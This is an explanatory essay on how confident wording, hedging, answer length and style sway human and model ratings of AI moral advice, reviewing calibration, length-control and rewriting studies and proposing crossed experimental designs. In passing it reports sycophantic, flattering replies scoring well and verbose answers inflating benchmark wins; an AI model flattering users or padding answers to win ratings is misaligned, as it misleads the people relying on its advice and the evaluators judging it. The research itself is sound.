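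Students who saw more confidence in an adviser also inferred more knowledge, and in the third experiment they credited the confident adviser with more correct predictions. Suppose one adviser gives a stock a 65% chance of rising and another gives it 95%. If the stock rises, both predicted correctly. The second adviser sounds better informed but may only be more confident. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a surer adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, students who enjoy demanding thought also seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly, so thoughtful raters may be no less prone to the heuristic.

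Confidence can make an adviser less credible once people see the adviser make a mistake, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that in the first of two experiments, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. They generally found an absolutely sure witness more credible than an unsure one. But when the witness was wrong about what time a thief had left the victim's room, they found the sure witness less credible than the unsure one.

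In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. These errors were unrelated to the accident, so people apparently used them to judge how far to trust a witness's confidence.

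In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on a witness's confidence when they have no other information. When they can see how well that confidence matches the witness's accuracy, they use that instead. Credibility then depends on whether the witness was justified in believing what they said.

### What could expose a moral mistake?

It is easy to establish when a thief left a room, but nobody can show in the same way that a woman was wrong to mention her brother's loan. If nobody ever finds out that a moral verdict was bad, a confident adviser gains credibility and doesn't lose it for being wrong.

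But some mistakes in moral advice can come to light. An adviser might confidently misstate the law on managing the money of someone with dementia, and the car accident experiment suggests that the error would damage trust in the moral verdict too. An adviser might also give contradictory advice, telling the sister to speak up and then telling the brother, when he describes the same events, that the loan is a private matter.

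A reader can sometimes tell that an adviser's confidence is unjustified without knowing the right answer. For example, an adviser that has heard only a sister's account cannot know why her brother wants her to keep quiet, so it has no basis for a firm statement about his motives. The result from MacCoun and his co-authors suggests that a reader who notices this should trust the adviser less.

Raters in most studies can't easily tell when moral advice is overconfident. They hear only one side of each dilemma, have little reason to look up the law, and never find out what happened to the people involved. Pairwise comparisons help a little, because one answer may mention a fact that the other gets wrong. But if two answers firmly recommend opposite things, the rater can conclude only that at least one is overconfident.

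### Why hedging might win

A hedged answer is less likely to offend people who disagree with its verdict. Suppose raters score advice from 1 to 7. They give the firm answer "tell the family" a 6 if they agree with it and a 3 if they don't, and everyone gives a cautious version of the same advice a 5. If half the raters agree with the verdict, the firm answer averages 4.5, which is lower than the cautious one. If 90% agree, the firm answer averages 5.7, which is higher. With these invented scores, the two answers tie when two-thirds of raters agree.

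Hedging might help most with dilemmas that divide people and hurt with those that don't. Few people would want an adviser to hedge about whether armed robbery is wrong. Hedging suits letters to a newspaper's ethics column better, because columns probably favor hard cases. But people who ask for advice usually want to know what to do, and "it depends" may annoy people on both sides of a dilemma equally.

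Hedging could also earn trust by suggesting that the adviser has taken the problem seriously. In the Harvard working paper *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu worry that an AI may win undeserved trust by appearing to struggle with a dilemma. They assume that people trust those who wrestle with hard moral choices, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Existing comparisons of AI and human advice do not show that advice must seem balanced to be rated highly. Raters scored GPT-4o above Appiah on most qualities but did not find it significantly more nuanced. In Howe and co-authors' comparison, people reportedly found ChatGPT more balanced than advice columnists but also more empathetic, so we can't tell how much the balance contributed to its ratings.

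### Assertive answers to factual questions

The best evidence that confident wording affects ratings of AI answers comes from tasks with a right answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models of that time, such as Meta's Llama 2, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

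Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. This adds to the difficulty of rating moral advice, which already lacks an answer key. A confident adviser stands to lose more when a factual mistake is discovered, but confident wording also makes readers less likely to notice the mistake.

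A separate group of crowd workers rated the texts for overall quality and gave the cautious ones the lowest ratings. Perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run either way, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main analysis, but the remaining cautious texts were still shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. A moral adviser can hedge for a better reason, by explaining why a choice is close, but the experiment did not test how people would rate that.

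Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of certainty in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). A model answered a multiple-choice or trivia question and then explained its answer. Participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the second of two main experiments, with 179 of the 301 participants, the researchers separately varied how certain the explanation sounded (low, medium or high) and how long it was, which gave nine versions.

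People's estimates changed with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Because the experiment varied length and certainty separately, it is better evidence for an effect of length than votes in chatbot arenas, where longer answers may also be better. The experiment used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, but the finding is about readers and may well apply to newer models.

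Participants who read ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the models were right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's probability for its answer, so that less probable answers were worded less confidently, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging was useful because it gave them information they otherwise lacked.

That remedy is difficult to apply to moral advice. Researchers can check whether trivia answers that a model gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, but nobody would know how to check a 70% probability for "she should tell the family".

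### What studies of moral advice did with certainty

None of the studies of moral advice by Aharoni, Dillion, Garcia, Maier or Meincke and their co-authors varied certainty alone. Before anyone rated the answers, Aharoni and his co-authors deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", and Garcia and co-authors discarded answers that gave no clear verdict. Removing some of the hedging was sensible for their purposes, but it means that neither study can show how hedging affects ratings.

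In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, published in Computers in Human Behavior, Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a moral adviser's manner but not its certainty. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, first chatted with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal, logical and efficient with others. It then gave a scripted verdict on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the sake of others or refusing to cause harm.

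The bot's manner by itself had little effect on how participants saw its moral agency or moral emotions, but it made a difference depending on the dilemma. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to trust the warm bot more and to see more moral emotion in it. In life-and-death cases, they saw more agency and emotion in the formal bot, especially when it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one.

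A formal, logical bot may well sound more certain than a friendly one. If so, this result would suggest that people want firmer advice when more is at stake. But the two bots differed in warmth, formality and use of emojis, and participants saw these differences in a chat about stress, before any moral question came up. In an interview with Dolan, Zhang said she and her colleague hope to study communicating uncertainty next.

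Even so, the result is a reason not to apply averages from chatbot arenas to moral advice. Arena voters tended to favour cheerful replies, but a cheerful tone might not raise ratings when a chatbot is recommending who should be left to die.

### How sure do models sound on moral questions?

How sure a model sounds depends partly on how the question is worded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. A separate model rewrote each post in the first person without the forum's jargon, and again in the third person, keeping the conflict the same. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged every version and explained their verdicts.

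The researchers measured certainty as the number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "perhaps" per 100 words of explanation. This score was 0.048 higher for the first-person rewrites than for the original posts, and 0.082 higher for the third-person rewrites. So the models hedged slightly more on the first-person rewrites than on the third-person ones.

The difference of 0.034 amounts to one extra marker of confidence in about 2,900 words, far too little for anyone reading a single paragraph to notice. The wording also did not vary fully independently of the substance, because the verdict changed for 21% of the first-person rewrites and 27% of the third-person ones.

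There is a bigger gap between how hard models rate a choice and how they choose. Hubbard and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 times each on dilemmas from an earlier experiment with people. In one, the head of a company can afford either to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution. Both options protect something that many people regard as sacred. The models rated such choices 4.69 for difficulty on average, about twice the 2.30 for choices between a sacred value and a worldly one such as profit.

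Yet in 87% of runs the models chose the first option, which was worker safety in one version and flood prevention in the other. According to Hubbard and her co-authors, people in earlier studies split about evenly on dilemmas like these. The models may therefore be more certain than people, in the sense that they make the same choice more consistently, but the study did not measure how certain their wording sounded. Some of this consistency may come from a preference for whichever option comes first, since the models picked the second option only 5% of the time when neither involved a sacred value.

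### Hedging from doubt and hedging from habit

A hedge helps readers only if it appears more often when the question is harder. If an adviser opens every answer with "moral questions have no simple answers", readers learn nothing about the particular case from the phrase, but it may still raise ratings by making the adviser seem humble.

For *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put five classic dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six other models. The models often hedged at first, with disclaimers that moral dilemmas lack universally accepted solutions, that the models had no personal preferences, or that context might change the judgement. These disclaimers often delayed a choice but seldom prevented one when the researchers insisted. Models usually defended their choices when challenged. Neuman and colleagues think the caution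 probably comes from how companies train chatbots to behave, though they could not test this.

In a clearer case from the Reddit study, models blamed the narrator alone 38% of the time when asked for a verdict first, but 9% of the time when given the story with no instructions. Without instructions, 21% of replies to the unaltered posts contained no verdict, and many of these were supportive and practical instead. The moral facts had not changed, so greater doubt about them cannot easily explain the drop in blame. The models may have taken the story alone as a request for support rather than judgement. The exact figures are uncertain because another model inferred the verdicts from free text, and two human annotators using the same five categories agreed on only 66% of a sample.

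To find out whether a hedge reflects real doubt, researchers need some independent measure of how doubtful the case is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model to judge 200 of the posts 15 times and measured how widely its verdicts spread over five categories:

H = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the 15 runs that ended in a given verdict, and the sum covers all five verdicts. H is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. A split of 14 to 1 gives about 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04, so it nearly always gave the same verdict on repeated runs. For all four models, rewording was more likely to change the verdict on posts with higher H.

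However, a low score does not show that a question is easy. The models in *Crocodile Tears* made nearly uniform choices on dilemmas that divide people. An adviser that hedged only when its own verdicts varied would sound sure about cases like the factory one, where many people would want it to admit that the choice is close. Disagreement among people, or among several different models, is a useful second measure.

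Some of the doubt that models express does pass this kind of test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also searched the reasoning that three models wrote before answering for places where a model re-checked its conclusion or considered another reading of the story. When one model did this for a post, the others did it for the same post 85% of the time. The researchers phrased the task in three ways. When models re-checked under all three phrasings, they kept the same verdict throughout only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never re-checked. So the models tended to re-check in cases that really were ambiguous.

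One of the three models, QwQ-32B, was a partial exception. It re-checked in 63% of its reasoning, often with the words "but wait", yet it changed its verdicts more than the other reasoning models did. Much of its apparent deliberation seems to have been habit. This doubt also appeared in the models' reasoning, which raters of moral advice normally don't see, and it may not appear in the final answer.

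### Removing the hedges by training

Developers can make a model much more direct without improving its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, using 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then judged which argument in every possible pair was better argued, and the training rewarded the kinds of argument that won.

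The model learned to sound firmer. Its use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. Of all the language features that the researchers measured, "must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward. They then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect replies to everyday advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
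| Siding with the narrator whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Changing the verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Recognising that an ambiguous case was ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model gave far fewer indirect replies, but it was almost as likely as before to tell both sides of a quarrel that they were in the right. It also became slightly worse at fables, the only test here with a clear right answer. Readers could not see this from a single confident reply.

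The drop in indirectness is probably smaller than the original estimate, because the model scored its own replies on that test. When a larger Gemma model scored them, the drop was 10.6 percentage points, about half as large. The trained model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before, so a failure to notice difficulty does not explain its firmer tone. Much of its earlier hedging may have been habit, although the advice posts and the ambiguous cases came from different tests.

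De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not ask anybody to rate the trained model's answers, so we don't know whether people would also prefer the firmer arguments. The untrained model's record offers some evidence that they would. When it judged 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it left a third of the pairs undecided and picked the argument that human raters preferred in 78.5% of the rest. But its judgments may not match people's when the arguments are written by a model.

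## When is a longer or clearer answer simply better advice?

A longer or clearer answer is better advice when the added words or better order help someone understand the choice they face. Words that only repeat a point or make it sound more impressive don't improve the advice, even when raters prefer the longer answer. A statistical correction for length applies equally to both kinds of added words, so it sometimes removes a bias and sometimes penalises good advice.

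### The case for style as a merit

The sister whose brother borrowed money from their mother will have to act on the advice she gets, and probably defend her decision to him. The two-sentence answer gives her a verdict and one reason, but it doesn't help her if he objects that the loan was a private matter between him and their mother. An answer that deals with this objection has to be longer, and it prepares her better. Clear order also helps, because she can only weigh reasons she can follow. On this view, raters who prefer long, well-organised answers are mostly recognising good advice, and adjusting their ratings for length removes part of a real difference in quality.

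The specialists who wrote the scoring criteria for *MoReBench* evidently value thoroughness and clarity. About 39% of their criteria concern whether a response identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions, 24% whether it explains how the considerations relate to one another, and 13% whether it sets out its reasoning clearly. A two-sentence answer would fail most of these criteria even if its verdict were wise.

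Wording can also change what an answer means. If an adviser calls the loan "hidden" instead of "private", the reader will probably think worse of the brother. Aharoni and colleagues had this kind of inference in mind when they conceded that style and content are hard to separate.

### Padding and extra reasons

An adviser can change an answer's padding, polish and tone without changing its verdict or reasons. The answer that deals with the brother's objection is better because of what it says about the objection. Another answer could be just as long but only repeat three times that the family needs accurate figures. If raters like both answers equally, their ratings are not evidence of moral quality.

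Even new reasons do not always improve an answer. Zhu and Lazar argue that moral reasoning means organising the relevant considerations, not listing as many as possible. They had models write lists of scoring criteria for MoReBench's dilemmas. GPT-5.4's lists captured 88% of the content of the specialists' criteria, but its ordinary answers scored only 68% against those same criteria. The model could evidently identify considerations that it left out of its answers. Some of those omissions may be failures, but others may be justified, because a good adviser does not mention every consideration.

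Answers of similar length can differ greatly in quality. To test their criteria, the MoReBench researchers asked experts to write good, middling and poor analyses of 30 cases, with each analysis around 500 words long, and the criteria separated the three levels. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern among LLM judges that score answers against a list of criteria. For any one question, longer answers tended to score higher because they covered more of the criteria. But one model's answers were about 520 characters long and another's about 230, and their average scores were almost identical, so a wordier style did not raise scores by itself.

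Without such a list, judges may reward padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three of the judges tended to prefer the longer answer, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. Claude also chose a complete answer over a cut-off one 96% of the time, so a judge can favour complete answers without favouring padded ones.

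*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that practising lawyers were swayed by length, or by something that comes with it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and the better document in a pair was nearly always longer. Twelve lawyers later judged pairs they had seen before, after the model had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the stronger one by roughly as much as it had been shorter. The stronger document's win rate fell from 70% to 44%.

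If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, the stronger document would win 57% of comparisons at equal length, and length would account for about two-thirds of its original lead. But Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may also contain more useful analysis. The result is compatible with a preference for length itself or for better analysis, and only experiments that hold the reasons fixed can distinguish the two.

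Medical advice is a more worrying example. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that more strongly preferred answers tended to score worse on the criteria that matter for safety. These correlations don't show that length misled anyone, but they do show that a preference for longer answers can coexist with worse advice.

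### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to correct for length, from 2024, concerns AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could easily raise a model's score by asking it for longer answers. When GPT-4 compared the baseline model's answers with its own ordinary ones, the model won 22.9% of the time if told to be concise and 64.3% if told to give as much detail as possible.

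Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. Their regression resembles the Bradley-Terry model with a style term:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b·s + g)))

Here d is the model's advantage over the baseline apart from length, b is the judge's preference for length, and s measures how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. The term g accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. Dubois and his co-authors calculate s by dividing the difference in length by its standard deviation and applying tanh, a function that flattens out for large differences. An extra hundred words therefore counts for less when one answer is already far longer than the other.

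They fit the regression to the judge's past choices, estimating a separate d and b for each model. They then set s to zero, calculate the model's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results. After this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when asked to be concise to 51.6% when asked to be verbose, so asking for more words no longer raised its win rate much.

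The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Length control is still used. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), for example, uses the length feature built into Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark.

### Why agreement with Arena is not enough

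Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Arena voters favour longer answers too, so a ranking that perfectly removed the influence of length should differ from one based on their votes.

The correlation can still rise if GPT-4 rewards length more than people do. Suppose an extra unit of length adds 0.7 to an answer's score with GPT-4 and 0.25 with Arena voters, a gap of 0.45. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's scores completely would shrink the gap to 0.25, with GPT-4 now rewarding length less than the voters do. Agreement would improve, but the voters' scores would still reflect their own preference for length. So the rise to 0.98 is good evidence that the correction made the benchmark more like Arena, but it isn't evidence that either one measures true quality.

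The correlation is also measured across whole models, some far stronger than others. A method can rank those models correctly and still be poor at identifying the better of two reasonable answers to a family dilemma.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) checked the corrected scores against people's choices more directly in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They recruited 25 people from the technology industry who knew about language models. The table shows how often each of three versions of GPT-4's answers beat a rival answer, also by GPT-4. In the last column, both answers fell in the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words.

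| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual rival | GPT-4 as judge, uncorrected | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled | People, rival of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because the corrected figures are further from people's choices in the first column than the uncorrected figures are. This comparison is unfair, since the correction is supposed to predict what people would choose if the answers were equally long, and the choices in the first column include people's taste for length. The last column is a better test, and the corrected figure is closer there in all three rows.

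But the correction did much worse with two other models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B, for which the corrected figure was closer in only three of six cases. It predicted that Llama's concise answers would win 25.7% of comparisons at equal length, but people chose them only 7.2% of the time. Short answers may lose because they leave out something useful, and the regression can't show what the same model would have written in a longer answer.

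### Information and length

Hu and his co-authors suggest that judges mainly like longer answers because they contain more information. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and is supposed to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. It is measured by entropy, a statistic that is, roughly, higher when a text is more varied.

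The researchers tested this split with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly, although their measured information was similar to the original's. When they asked for more or less detail without otherwise restricting the answers, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. GPT-4's preferences evidently did not depend on length alone, which supports the view that a preference for length is partly a preference for content.

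The split is less helpful for moral advice, because entropy doesn't measure relevance. A paragraph on the history of dementia research would add information to the sister's answer without helping her decide. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows that the amount of information can mislead models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in about a third of pairs, but only slightly more often than guessing when it was the wrong choice in half.

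Desirability is also not fully independent of length. Hu and his co-authors say the triple copies failed because they lost consistency, and that excessive length can make an answer less desirable. When they asked GPT-4 for 800 to 1,000 words, its answers won 67% of comparisons with its ordinary ones, and 71% when they asked for 600 to 800.

Repetition may also fool people more easily than this experiment suggests, because it is harder to spot when a point is reworded than when the same text is pasted three times.

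### One coefficient for two kinds of length

In an invented extension of the sister's case, her younger brother is about to quit his job to care for their mother because he thinks there is no money for a carer. The short answer doesn't mention him. One longer answer points out that he might keep his job if the family knew about the loan. Another, equally long, only repeats that good planning requires accurate information.

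Suppose that mentioning the younger brother adds 0.6 to an answer's score on the Bradley-Terry scale, repetition adds nothing, and raters add 0.3 to either longer answer just for its length. The answer that mentions the brother then leads the short answer by 0.9, and the one that repeats itself leads it by 0.3.

A researcher now estimates the raters' taste for length from a large collection of similar pairs. In half of them the longer answer adds a relevant point, and in the other half it repeats itself. If length is the only feature in the regression, its coefficient will be about 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. It should be 0.3, but the regression has counted some of the value of the relevant points as a taste for length. Subtracting 0.6 from both leads gives the following win rates against the short answer:

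| Longer answer | Before adjustment | After adjustment | What raters would choose without a taste for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the younger brother | 71% | 57% | 65% |
| Repeats itself | 57% | 43% | 50% |

The adjustment penalises both answers by the same amount. It rightly removes the repetitive answer's lead, but also ranks it below a short answer with the same substance. The answer that mentions the younger brother should lead the original by 0.6 on substance, but keeps a lead of only 0.3. It could now lose to a third answer that is as short as the original and only 0.4 better.

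The researcher could avoid this by adding a term for whether an answer mentions everyone affected. But somebody would then have to read the answers and decide who is affected and whether it matters, which is a moral judgement about substance that the researcher had hoped to get from the ratings.

Correcting too much for length can also make short answers look better than they are. Dubois and his co-authors imagined a developer who cuts nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters, sparing only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. When they did this to GPT-4's answers, its uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%. The regression used for the correction attributed the losses to shortness, although the truncated answers said almost nothing. Limiting the size of the length effect in the regression lowered the corrected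 win rate to 12.2%.

### When to adjust

Adjusting ratings for length works best when length varies for reasons unrelated to substance, as when a developer tells a model to be wordy to raise its leaderboard ranking. It is riskier when a study compares a chatbot with people who had little time to write, since their answers may be short because they considered less.

Longer answers often contain more substance, so adjusting ratings for length will usually remove some of the credit they deserve. If an AI still leads after the adjustment, length alone is unlikely to explain its lead, but a lead that disappears may have come from either padding or better reasons.

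Some corrections deliberately reward brevity. MoReBench has a second score, which multiplies the ordinary one by 1,000 and divides it by the model's average length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters gets 30, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters keeps its 40. MoReBench justifies this on the grounds that people have limited time for moral decisions. Brevity is reasonable to value, but rewarding it is different from estimating how much length biased a judge. The correction also changed the rankings in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, where smaller models had the highest ordinary scores for their reasoning but the largest models had the highest corrected scores.

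Correcting a score for length also doesn't remove the effect of unmeasured style, such as warmth, and length is a poor proxy for it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer replies generally scored higher for sycophancy. But when users wanted flattery, the pattern reversed, because the most flattering replies were short and effusive. Adjusting for length would not remove the appeal of those replies.

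Researchers can add a term for warmth, as Arena did for tone, but they then have to decide whether warmth is a bias. Kind wording may help a frightened person think clearly about a hard choice. If it does, subtracting its effect would again be over-control.

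## How can a study separate style from moral substance?

The best way to separate style from moral substance is to take the verdict and reasons from each human and AI answer, write them in both a human style and an AI style, and have people rate all the versions. Simpler designs leave some differences in style uncontrolled. All these designs depend on changing the writing without changing the advice, which is difficult.

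### Capping and matching length

The simplest step is to limit the length of the AI's answers, as Aharoni and his co-authors did, or to compare only answers of similar length. If raters still prefer the AI's answers at equal length, length is not the reason. But those answers may be warmer, more formal or better organised, so style could still explain the preference.

Matching can also distort the sample. Suppose a researcher collects hundreds of answers and keeps only pairs that differ in length by less than a tenth. Most of the remaining human answers will be unusually long, and most of the AI answers unusually short. The people who wrote the most may also have thought the hardest, so the study could be comparing the most careful people's answers with the model's shortest ones.

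Capping the length of answers may change what a model advises. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether small language models favoured the same values in short and long answers. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma can disclose her health status, which reflects values such as honesty and courage, or keep quiet, which reflects privacy and independence. From these choices, the researchers estimated how strongly each model favoured each of 301 values. For the long answers, they asked each model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for its preferred values, and measured how early each value appeared.

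Preferences in the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long ones. Lists of 5 arguments also agreed less with the lists of 10 and 20 than those two did with each other. Some of the mismatch between short and long answers may come from how Nair and Wang measured preferences, since a model can mention privacy first and still recommend disclosure. They also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may be more consistent.

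These results are a good reason to check whether a 600-character cap would reverse a verdict, though they don't show that it would. A researcher can give the model each dilemma several times with the cap and several times without. If the capped and uncapped answers disagree more often than the uncapped answers disagree with each other, the cap has probably changed the substance.

### Rewriting one source in the other's style

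Rewriting can change many features of style at once, including vocabulary, tone and organisation. A researcher might rewrite the AI's answers in plain, hurried prose, then see whether people still prefer them to the human answers. But the rewriting may also change the advice.

Even light editing by a language model can change what a text says. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) tested this on essays that people wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use. A model that was given expert feedback on an essay and asked to correct only the grammar still significantly altered the meaning. In a separate experiment on how people write with these models, extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side on the question. A model that rewrites moral advice might similarly soften a verdict, and raters' reactions to the softer verdict would then look like an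 effect of style.

In the sister's case, the original advice might be "she should tell the others about the loan". A smoother version might say that she "could gently encourage her brother to be open about the loan". This changes the advice as well as making the tone kinder, though the two versions sound alike. It leaves the brother to tell the family, who may never hear about the money.

To catch such changes, someone who has not seen the original should read the rewrite and list its verdict, any conditions on it, its reasons and the facts it relies on. Another person should do the same for the original. If the lists differ, the rewrite needs correcting. The researchers who did the rewriting shouldn't make these lists, because they know what the text is supposed to mean and may not notice a missing reason.

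Garcia and colleagues rewrote the AI's answers but not the human ones, so any harm from the rewriting affected only the AI's answers. Rewriting the human answers in a similar way would make the test fairer.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a single feature of a text affects its score from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The method rewrites the text to change the feature, rewrites it again to change the feature back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Comparing two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, cancels some of the rewriter's side effects.

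One study tested this on film reviews, using a feature that should not matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", then rewrote that version to start with "It was great". Both rewrites scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also fixed the typos, without being asked to.

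The two ways of estimating the effect of the opening vowel give very different answers:

Original minus rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Restored version minus rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Rewriting a review to remove its opening vowel also removes its typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite makes the vowel look harmful. A second rewrite restores the vowel but not the typos, so comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer. As Reber and colleagues added more typos across many reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

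The method also gave much smaller estimates of real reward models' bias towards length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about observational evidence on length, but they did not test human raters.

A researcher could apply the method to moral advice by rewriting an AI answer in an undergraduate's style, then rewriting the result in the AI's style. Raters would compare the two rewrites. If the first rewrite drops a reason and the second doesn't put it back, both versions lack it and the comparison is still fair.

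But the method only works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewriting. This seems likely for typos, which GPT-4o nearly always corrected, but less likely for moral reasons. A model asked to write a fuller, more polished answer may add a consideration, and one asked to write plainly may remove it. Then the polished version would have better substance as well as a different style, and rewriting twice would not cancel the difference. The method also assumes that the side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the style, for example that fixing a typo helps a plain answer as much as a polished one.

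Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective. They found it fairly easy to do by reading the rewrites, but they were changing features such as sentiment in film reviews. Judging rewrites of moral advice also requires the independent lists of verdicts and reasons.

### The crossed design

A crossed design combines each source's substance with each style. This produces four kinds of answer, and the researcher assigns people at random to read them. In an invented example, people rate the answers from 1 to 7, with these averages:

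| | Human style | AI style | Gain from AI style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human substance | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| AI substance | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Gain from AI substance | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

An ordinary study would compare only the human answer in human style with the AI answer in AI style, and would find a gap of 0.9 points. Including the other two averages shows that AI style adds 0.7 points to either substance, and AI substance adds 0.2 points in either style. Style therefore explains about three-quarters of the AI's lead.

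As a formula:

rating = 4.2 + 0.2·A + 0.7·S + c·A·S

Here A is 1 if the substance comes from the AI and 0 if it comes from a person, and S is 1 if the answer is in AI style and 0 if it is in human style. The interaction c measures how much the benefit of AI style depends on the substance, and it is zero in the table.

The same gap of 0.9 can arise when style and substance interact. Suppose human substance scores 4.2 in human style and 5.0 in AI style, while AI substance scores 4.7 and 5.1. Raters then prefer the AI's substance by 0.5 points in human style, but by only 0.1 in the more polished AI style. The polish would hide a difference in substance that raters could otherwise see. This is the most worrying result for anyone who uses ratings to find the better advice.

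The interaction could also go the other way. Suppose human substance scores 4.2 in human style and 4.5 in AI style, while AI substance scores 4.3 and 5.1. AI style then adds 0.8 to the AI's substance but only 0.3 to the human's. Perhaps the AI weighs several considerations against one another, and readers can't follow them in two hurried sentences. The extra half point would come from the combination of style and substance, so a single percentage for how much of the AI's lead style explains would be misleading.

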